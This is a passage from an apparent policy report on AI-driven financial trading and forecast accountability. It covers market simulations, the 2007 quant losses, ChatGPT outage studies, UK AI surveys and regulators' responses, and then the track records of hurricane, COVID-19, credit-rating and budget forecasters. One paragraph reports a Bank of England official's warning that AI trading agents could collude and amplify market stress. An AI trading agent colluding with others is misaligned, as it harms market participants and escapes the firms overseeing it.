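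The traders in Ross and colleagues' market all start with the same limited amounts of cash and shares. They therefore run out of cash at about the same time and stop buying together, whatever model they use. Real funds differ in size, positions and rules about what they may own, so the simulation probably overstates how closely their trades would match.

Real firms also have data that their competitors lack, such as card spending or a supplier's order book, and they may instruct or train the same model differently. The results for the R1 copies with separate readings suggest that private data would make firms' trades differ more even if their models reasoned in the same way. But private data help only if they substantially affect the decision. A fund that uses the same news and model as everyone else, plus a small private data set, may be much less independent than its managers think.

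In practice, people can overrule a model, but none of these experiments includes that possibility. A manager might cancel a sale because eight identical warnings look suspicious, or might panic and sell despite the model's recommendation to hold. Firms could find out which happens more often by recording every override and its result. These records would also show whether the human check they advertise has any effect.

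The markets are also much simpler than real ones. Ross and colleagues' market has a single share, and the experimenters fix its value in advance. No rival studies the AI traders and profits from their predictable mistakes, as a hedge fund surely would. Such a rival might correct the price, or feed the models false news and trade against them.

Small details of a simulation can also determine its result. Hansen and Lee report that Muntoni's 2025 experiment on price expectations also found that AI traders kept prices steadier and closer to true value than people did, but that the finding didn't hold up when the instructions or the randomness setting changed. Most of the models in these experiments are well behind current ones. Percentages from these studies are not reliable estimates for real markets.

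The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a larger test, *Project Logos* (2026). They will have language models manage simulated portfolios over time and compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, and how the models respond to limits on what they can do. As of June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had posted no results on the project's page.

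BIS also plans to examine whether the models amplify shocks in stressed markets and which interventions change their behavior. The most useful version of this study would put several companies' models in the same market and give some of them false news. That would directly test whether using different vendors protects investors. Ross and colleagues' data include only three same-company pairs, too few to settle the question.

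## What real markets and surveys show about shared models

The best-documented case of similar trading models failing together happened in August 2007, long before language models. The evidence is messier than evidence from a simulated market because nobody could see every trader's information, but it comes from real traders, many of whom had borrowed heavily.

### The quant funds' losses of August 2007

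In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer model had the worst losses in their history. Most were market-neutral, meaning they balanced long and short positions, as FutureSearch's share portfolio does, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month to date. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

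Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best, betting that the gap will close.

| Date in 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
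| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the variation in the strategy's 2006 returns. A fund whose borrowing multiplied its returns by four would have lost about 27%. But the strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week, because it recovered most of the loss on Friday.

Khandani and Lo infer from this pattern that a large fund or a bank's trading desk, perhaps losing money on mortgage debt, was forced to sell to raise cash quickly. It sold its shares and bought back the ones it had sold short, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then reached their own loss limits and sold too. When the selling stopped, prices recovered, but the funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the rebound.

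An earlier crisis had barely affected the same strategy. On August 21, 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million in a day, the simulated strategy gained 1.04%. By 2007 investors had put much more money into strategies of this kind, and competition had cut the simulated strategy's average return from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13%, before trading costs. Funds had to borrow more to keep investors' returns up, so they were less able to wait out a loss.

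This is a reconstruction, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and their evidence indirect. Their follow-up with transaction data, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), puts the main forced sale on the morning of August 6, a day before the simulated losses began. It also suggests that market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, began pulling back on August 8. Some of the later losses may therefore have come from a shortage of buyers.

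This could happen to funds that had no software in common, as long as their models led them to the same stocks. The models' forecasts didn't need to be wrong either, since prices largely returned to where they had been. A fund with an excellent track record could have forecast correctly that week and still lost a fifth of its money because of what other funds owned.

It is still risky for investors to follow similar strategies with borrowed money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank's market contacts suggest that selling by these funds helped push up French borrowing costs. This time, the trouble hardly spread to other markets.

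### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes has outages while stock markets are open. These outages are unrelated to any particular company's prospects, so researchers use them as natural experiments. If investors rely on ChatGPT, trading should change during an outage.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. According to Singapore Management University, where Cheng teaches, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during the outages. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), the effect was stronger for companies with fresh news or many short-term institutional owners. This suggests that professionals, not only amateurs, were using ChatGPT.

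Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, asks whether ChatGPT also makes small investors trade alike. The study covers 2,340 US shares and 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, and share prices moved together less. A single common factor normally explained 17.0% of the variation in returns across the market, but only 11.4% during outages. The market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%, more than twice the percentage fall in the company-specific part.

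Both studies found calmer prices during outages, but they explain the calm in opposite ways. Cheng and colleagues think fewer well-informed investors were trading, and they link AI-assisted trading to more informative share prices in the long run. Xiaoxue He thinks ChatGPT normally leads many small investors to overreact together. Later price movements can help decide between these explanations, because a price move based on real information should last and an overreaction should fade. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall briefly after heavy retail selling and then recover within days. This pattern weakened during outages, but most of the differences were only borderline significant.

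In Xiaoxue He's data, small investors' orders were slightly more one-sided during ChatGPT outages, although the difference wasn't significant. This result also fits the overreaction account poorly, because if ChatGPT pushes these investors to the same side of the market, their orders should be less one-sided when it fails. The study's evidence that ChatGPT coordinates trades is that the balance between buying and selling became less steady during outages.

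The fall in market-wide volatility also seems too large for a 6% drop in retail trading alone to explain. Professionals lost ChatGPT at the same times, and with only 21 outages, a few quiet afternoons could have affected the average. The study has no data on what investors asked, what ChatGPT answered, which accounts used it or who switched to a rival chatbot. Any switching would make the measured effect too small.

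The outage studies therefore provide fairly good evidence of the short-run effect of losing one chatbot, but much weaker evidence that its users make the same mistakes. Xiaoxue He calls the effect "GenAI-induced herding" but attributes it to investors' use of one shared source, not to imitation, so "correlated errors" would be a better name.

WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) offers more direct evidence that investors trade in the direction AI suggests. It reports that retail trades began to line up with an AI's reading of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and that the alignment fell away during outages. Short sellers had already followed similar signals for years. The AI may not be the source of the shared view, however. A researcher named Wu, who studied investors' questions to an AI platform, told CUHK Business School that generative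 AI mostly "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". Investors who trust the AI's answers may still strengthen that sentiment by trading on them.

Comparisons of the years before and after ChatGPT's launch are less reliable. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* summarises one that covers November 2021 to November 2023 and finds that volatility fell and liquidity improved after the launch for companies about which a lot of information is available. This appears to contradict the outage studies, but 2022 was an unusually turbulent year for US shares, so volatility would probably have fallen afterwards even without ChatGPT.

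Outage studies also miss any influence that AI has already had on trading software. *AIDA* (2026) matched a registry of 5,868 AI outages with trading records from two blockchains. During outages, people released less new trading code, but the bots they had already released kept trading as usual. If one model had written the same flaw into a hundred bots, an outage would not have stopped the bots or revealed the flaw.

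*Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds adopting generative AI earned 2 to 4% a year more than other hedge funds, after adjusting for risk, and attributes this partly to the funds' own AI specialists. These returns don't show whether the funds trade alike, and funds with different specialists may well reach different conclusions. To find out, researchers would have to compare the funds' holdings before and after they adopted AI, and check whether holdings grew more alike among funds using the same model than among funds using different models.

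### How financial firms use AI

Few financial firms let AI trade by itself. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published their latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of their AI systems, more than any other area.

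The survey included more detailed questions about AI agents for 105 of the firms. Of these firms, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades or planned to within a year.

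Large trading firms seem similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times article relayed in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), cites a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body.

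Using AI for research is low-risk for the firm because a person still decides whether to trade. It may be riskier for the market, because analysts at many funds could rely on the same model's faulty summary and independently approve the same bad purchase. Each fund would truthfully report that humans make its trading decisions. The survey figures show that fully autonomous traders are unlikely to cause a crash for now, but they don't rule out many people trading on the same model's mistake.

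### Dependence on a few suppliers

British financial firms increasingly buy AI from outside suppliers, especially for the systems that matter most to them. The 2026 figures below come from DIGIT. Most of the earlier ones come from *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) and the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

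| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among the most important systems | not given | 35% | 53% |
| Top three suppliers' share of cloud services | not given | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warn that different firms answered each time, so the trends are approximate. The last row also compares slightly different things, because the 2026 figure includes other computing services.

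Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of their own AI, but only 24% had deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI, and that 81% relied on assurances and contracts. More than half found it difficult to apply their usual model checks to a supplier's model. A firm that can't properly examine its supplier's system is unlikely to know how often that system makes the same mistakes as a competitor's.

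Sharing a cloud provider is a different risk from sharing a model. A data centre failure may leave many firms unable to trade, but they notice at once, whereas a shared model can overvalue the same bonds for every client while appearing to work. The 2024 survey measured concentration among model suppliers separately and found that the top three accounted for 44% of those reported, well below the cloud figure.

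The leading models are already widely used worldwide. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Two respondents picked at random would both use OpenAI's about 58% of the time. At least 33% of respondents used both OpenAI's and Google's, so many firms have a second model available. These figures don't show whether firms use it to check the first model's investment advice or for unrelated tasks.

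### What the authorities propose

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how AI trading could threaten financial stability in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI yet but was watching for herding, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

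The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, saying it was running simulations and analysing scenarios, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It also cited its regular surveys and the AI Consortium, a forum it runs with the FCA and outside experts. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) said the forum would report later in the year on risks including dependence on a few model providers.

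The Bank had begun to study the problem, but the committee's complaint is still partly fair, because studying herding doesn't limit it and the most advanced measures address other risks. The Treasury has designated four cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical suppliers, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. That oversight covers whether the services keep running, and wouldn't detect a model that gives every client the same bad advice.

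In June, Breeden went further and asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She also asked whether trading agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability. She raised both as questions for research, including the simulations with the Bank for International Settlements, and did not formally propose either.

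A halt could give people time to find a false report or a broken model before traders commit more money based on it. August 2007 shows how hard it would be to choose the trigger. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days of the simulated losses, and its 3% fall on the third was well short of the 7% at which US exchanges now first halt all trading. A halt based on the index would not have helped the quant funds. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts. If nobody corrects the shared mistake during the halt, the same models will produce the same advice when trading resumes.

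A kill switch that stops only AI agents would need a reliable way to tell which orders come from them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Even if every AI order were correctly labelled, the switch would miss trades that people make on a model's advice.

By November, official warnings had become more specific. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Two weeks later, the Bank said in its stability report that shared technologies and providers were deepening the links between financial firms. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considered agents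 to be in limited use in systemically important functions, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms give them more authority. The Committee also noted that harm could occur even when each agent works as intended.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, takes a firm-by-firm approach. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for AI. Business Quarter counts 12 practices, in areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. With better testing, each firm should make fewer mistakes. But a firm could follow all 12 practices and still own the same shares as its competitors for the same reasons.

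### Disclosures that would reveal common dependence

Suppose 20 funds each hold $50 million of a company's shares, which normally trade $250 million a day. Each fund could truthfully report that it can sell its holding in two days while accounting for only a tenth of the trading. If all 20 tried at once, they would sell $500 million a day, twice the normal volume. A regulator could see this only by adding up the funds' positions, including short positions and borrowing.

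Regulators can see overlap in firms' positions only after the firms have traded. To see it earlier, they would need to know which model and version each firm uses, which decisions depend on it and how much money those decisions involve. Vendors would also have to name the models underneath their products, because a count of suppliers could miss two firms that buy advice from different vendors running on the same OpenAI model. Vendors should also report the dates of major updates, since one update could change the advice to hundreds of clients at once.

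A complete list of models can't show how similarly they behave. Regulators could test this by sending identical scenarios, some containing false news, to many firms' systems and comparing the responses, as Ross and colleagues did in the laboratory. Where people make the final decision, the test should include them, because their judgement may make the firms' trades differ. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) proposes a related measure of how vulnerable markets are to clients of AI wealth advisers all selling at once.

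Firms would reasonably object to publishing their positions and methods, and a public list of crowded shares could start the rush to sell that regulators fear. Firms could instead report to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish totals after a delay. Some public information would probably help. Khandani and Lo thought in late 2007 that another forced sale in the near future would do less damage, because investors had learned more about how much money was in these strategies.

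## What happens where forecasters already publish their results

Hurricane forecasters, epidemic modellers, credit-rating agencies and budget officials already publish how their forecasts turned out, in some cases because the law requires it. The effects have varied a lot. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) could judge a new AI model within one season because it already scored every model it used. Rating agencies have published default statistics for years, but there is little sign that their ratings improved as a result.

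### How the National Hurricane Center scores forecasts

Every six hours during a storm, NHC forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, it compares each forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. If forecasters issued a special update between regular forecasts, the original still counts, so they can't remove an error from the record by correcting it quickly. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules and gives the results for 2025.

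Some storms are harder to forecast than others, so NHC also runs a simple baseline model. For a storm's path, the baseline uses only how past storms moved and how the current one is moving, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's two-day Atlantic forecasts missed the storm's centre by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, compared with 190.6 for the baseline, an error reduction (or "skill") of 72%.

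The baseline is most useful in a difficult year. NHC's two-day forecasts of wind speed were off by an average of 13.7 knots in 2025, 37% more than the average of 10.0 over the previous five seasons. But the baseline's error rose by 40%, because many of the year's storms strengthened unusually fast, so NHC's skill rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. NHC still missed its official target of 10 knots, because the target is set in raw error, which doesn't account for how hard the storms were to forecast. A contract that penalised a vendor for raw error could likewise penalise it for a difficult year even if its skill had improved.

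NHC compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, so unlike ForecastBench, it doesn't need to adjust scores for difficulty. It leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time.

### Judging AI models in 2025 and 2026

NHC first used AI models in live operations in 2025. The table gives average errors for that season, in nautical miles for the track (the path of the storm's centre) and in knots for wind speed. HCCA combines models, giving more weight to those with better past results, and is designed to correct their biases.

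| Forecaster | Atlantic track, 3 days | Atlantic track, 5 days | Pacific track, 3 days | Pacific track, 5 days | Atlantic wind, 3 days | Pacific wind, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC's official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| HCCA | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| US global physics model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 | 25.8 | 17.1 |
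| Baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 | 31.0 | 19.3 |

DeepMind's three-day track error was 18% lower than NHC's in the Atlantic and 14% lower in the Pacific. NHC's forecasters were using DeepMind's model as guidance by then, so on average they lost accuracy by departing from its track forecasts, as language models did by departing from the market price on ForecastBench. But the forecasters had little experience with the model and good reason not to rely on it in its first season.

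The Atlantic comparison includes 103 three-day forecasts, but the effective sample is smaller because they cover at most 11 storms, and successive forecasts for one storm are only six hours apart. The Pacific results come from different storms and are in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Because NHC publishes these figures, anyone can check what its staff claim. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That fits the comparison for 2023 to 2025, which doesn't include DeepMind's model. But in 2025 DeepMind's model had a lower track error than the official forecast up to four days ahead in the Atlantic, and from a day and a half onwards in the Pacific.

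Another AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, shows why NHC scores track and wind speed separately. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 the AI model beat the Centre's physics-based model on track but had essentially no skill on wind speed. A coastal town that trusted the model because of its track scores could have badly underestimated the winds. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that a correction the Centre introduced in August 2026 cut the wind-speed error by a factor of three in a backtest on the 2025 season. The correction doesn't yet cover the sets of multiple runs that forecasters mainly use.

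NHC has not yet published its official scores for 2026. In preliminary figures compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts through September 6 were up to 30% more accurate than NHC's. On wind speed, DeepMind was only about as accurate as NHC, and HCCA did best. Only one of the Atlantic's ten named storms became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so much of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific.

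That hurricane, Isaias, struck Florida in October. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that, three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving NHC. The result is impressive but covers only one storm, and while at NHC Hogsett warned against judging a new tool by a single success or failure.

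### How the scores affect hurricane forecasts

The public can also see a summary of NHC's track record in its storm maps. Each map shows a cone where the centre of the storm will probably go, made up of circles that would have contained two-thirds of NHC's forecast errors over the previous five years. For 2026, the Atlantic circle for three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles, five fewer than in 2025. A vendor of forecasting agents could similarly print, next to each 80% forecast, how often its earlier 80% forecasts came true.

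NHC measures how much its forecasts change from one cycle to the next, as well as how accurate they are, because a county can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours. Lowry writes that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much lower track errors than NHC's, but at first they changed far more between cycles. A leaderboard based only on average error would not have shown that drawback.

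The National Hurricane Center's track errors for one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Better satellites, computers and models surely explain most of this, and nobody can tell how much the published scores contributed. The scores' effect is easier to see in which models the forecasters trust and how they combine them.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, dozens of teams submitted forecasts in a common format that specified the places, dates and way of stating uncertainty. The Hub combined them into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications.

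*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The score penalises a range for being too wide and for missing the outcome. The naive baseline predicted that deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure, with a range based on the size of past week-to-week changes. The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and five of the other models.

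| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline. (The 34% given in the discussion of averaging matches the reduction for its single best estimates, without the ranges.) Of the 26 models other than the ensemble and the baseline, nine did no better than the baseline, so a health department would have done as well by using last week's deaths as its forecast. One of the nine was itself a very simple model, but many of these teams had epidemiologists, detailed data and weeks of work behind them.

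The ensemble was only slightly better than the two best single models, but in April 2020 nobody knew which two those would be. Although the ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. That reliability is probably more useful to a hospital planner than an occasional excellent forecast.

The models were least accurate when forecasts were most needed. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Errors were about 76% larger for forecasts made four weeks ahead than for those made one week ahead. Some of the error may also reflect people's reactions to the forecasts, and scores can't distinguish a bad forecast from one that persuaded people to stay at home. The Hub asked teams to allow for all possible changes in policy and behavior, but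 most assumed a particular course.

Forecasts of new cases were much less reliable than forecasts of deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level, and 11 did nationally. Their abstract states that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which gives a better impression than these counts support.

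These scores changed what officials published, but slowly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges for state-level cases contained the outcome less than half the time, even for forecasts one week ahead. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the Hub cut its main ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks to one in September 2021 because the longer ones were unreliable. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, 13 months after that first clear failure. By then the Omicron variant was spreading, and in most places the last forecasts missed badly at every horizon.

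The format was easy to reuse. In 2021 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started a similar hub for 32 countries, with a standard format and the same kind of baseline, as *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. US rules require registered agencies to publish how many borrowers in each rating category defaulted or moved to another category over one, three and ten years. In the European Union, agencies must send their performance data to a public database run by the European Securities and Markets Authority.

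The US Government Accountability Office found in 2010 that investors couldn't properly compare the performance of credit rating agencies, because each agency calculated its figures in its own way. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission required them to use a single method.

Even with a common method, investors can check only whether credit ratings ranked bonds correctly, because agencies generally don't commit to a probability of default for each rating. An AA bond should be safer than an A bond, but no default rate, however high, shows by itself that an AA rating was wrong. Forecasting agents are easier to hold to account in this respect because they state probabilities, and enough outcomes can show that a figure such as 7% was wrong.

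Defaults on highly rated bonds are also very rare in normal years and tend to come in clusters, so a rating agency's record can look excellent until a crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Earlier default statistics gave little warning, partly because many of these securities were new kinds of product with no default history.

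Evidence that publication improved ratings is weak. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, studied corporate bonds before and after the 2010 law, which tightened regulation of rating agencies and made them easier to sue. They found that ratings became lower but not more accurate. Agencies issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The study can't isolate the effect of publishing results because the law changed liability and disclosure together, but the findings give reason to doubt that more regulation automatically produces better forecasts.

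There is also little direct evidence that investors use the statistics to choose between agencies. Many have limited reason to, because the company issuing a bond usually picks and pays the agency, and some funds and insurers must follow ratings under their own or a regulator's rules. An agency with a poor record can therefore keep its customers.

### Official budget forecasts

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, produces the government's official economic and budget forecasts. By law it must assess their accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines forecasts for the financial year 2024–25, when the government borrowed £152 billion.

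| Forecast made in | Forecast borrowing | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (central scenario) | £116 billion | £36 billion |
| March 2023 | £85 billion | £66 billion |
| March 2024 | £87 billion | £65 billion |

The oldest forecast came closest on borrowing, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It was £216 billion too low on spending and £180 billion too low on tax and other receipts, because its forecasters could not have foreseen the inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Anyone who ranked the three forecasts by their borrowing totals would have chosen the wrong one as a model. The OBR avoids this mistake by breaking each forecast error into its parts.

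The March 2024 forecast got receipts almost exactly right, so nearly all of its shortfall came from spending. Inflation and interest rates caused part of it, and the government's decision that autumn to raise departmental budgets caused another part. The OBR bases its central forecast on the government's stated policy, so ministers can make the forecast wrong by changing that policy. The report calls such gaps "differences" and keeps the word "errors" for mistakes that the OBR would have corrected had it noticed them. The distinction is fair, but it tempts a forecaster judging its own work to classify too much as "differences".

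The OBR had underestimated how far higher energy prices would feed into wages and other prices, so in response to the evaluation it revised that assumption and some of its equations for short-term inflation. Energy prices rose sharply again in early 2026, providing a first test of the revisions.

Some economists argued that the October 2024 forecast from the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) underestimated how much extra government spending would raise growth. The OBR's first analysis found this unlikely. One year of growth data can't show who is right, and the OBR plans to look again when it has more. Because the OBR is assessing criticism of its own forecast, outsiders may reasonably want someone else to check.

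### Conditions for a useful record

Hurricane and epidemic forecasters benefit from quick and frequent outcomes. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 and knew within days how each had turned out. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) gets results for one financial year at a time, so it can investigate why a forecast missed but has too few results for much statistical analysis. A forecasting agent's answers about next month's events could support a record like the NHC's, but its answers about 2040 will at best be reviewed as the OBR reviews its forecasts, by investigating why they missed.

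A common format also mattered because it let the Hub score dozens of outside teams' models with one program and merge their forecasts into a combined forecast that was more accurate than nearly all of them. Vendors could use a common format too, but it would have to include a naive baseline. Comparison with such a baseline showed that about a third of the COVID-19 death models were no more accurate than repeating the previous week's number.

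None of these four fields has a fully independent scorer, which complicates the case for having one. NHC scores its own forecasts and also determines the storm track they are scored against. In the deaths evaluation, a model from the Hub's own university ranked second, behind only the ensemble. The arrangement works tolerably well for both organizations because they fixed their scoring rules in advance and published the data. Anyone can download NHC's individual errors since 1970 from its *Forecast Verification* page. A company that sells forecasts has more to gain from a flattering score than a public agency does, so its customers should want an outside scorer as well as the data.

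Someone also has to act on the scores. The CDC had good evidence that its case forecasts were failing for over a year before it stopped publishing them, and bond investors often can't act on the scores at all. A published record would do more good if the issuer said beforehand what level of error would make it withdraw a forecast.

### What governments disclose about their own algorithms

Governments also buy and build forecasting products, and some now publish registers of them. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a template public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose and how officials use it. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Departments began phasing in mandatory use in March 2024, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic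 Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

Progress was slow at first but has picked up. The government promised to publish records of all the relevant tools that its departments had identified by March 2025, and it did so by the end of that year. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports 125 records. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments withhold information that would harm someone's commercial interests or help people game the system. Enforcement is fairly weak. Departments seeking approval for certain high-risk spending must explain how they will meet the requirement, but their requests aren't automatically rejected if they say they won't meet it, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

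The White House Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. For "high-impact" uses, which significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must test the system before launch and monitor its performance afterwards.

Neither system seems to require accuracy figures like those NHC publishes every spring. The UK template has room for a model's performance, but a department can fill it with test results from before launch. The American memorandum requires agencies to monitor tools after launch, but not to publish the resulting accuracy figures. A health department could therefore file a complete record for a tool that forecasts hospital admissions without anyone outside knowing whether it was more accurate than simply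 reusing last year's numbers. Outsiders could check this if each record had one more line giving the tool's average error over the past year next to that of a naive baseline.

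## Four forecasting products that failed or were challenged

Google Flu Trends, an epidemic model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the home-buying business Zillow Offers and the defence company Rhombus Power all got into trouble over forecasts. Public data eventually exposed the errors in the first three. The dispute over Rhombus is about whether it could ever do what it advertised, and much of the evidence comes from internal emails and military assessments.

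### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States from web searches. The CDC already measured the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but published the figure with a delay of one to two weeks. Google could count searches within about a day, so its service in effect forecast what the CDC was about to report.

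Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common search terms in the United States and tested how closely each one had followed the CDC's figures in nine regions since 2003. They ranked the terms and added them together from the top until the fit stopped improving, which left 45 terms. The final model was a straight line:

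logit(share of doctor visits) = constant + slope × logit(share of searches),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). On data held back for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

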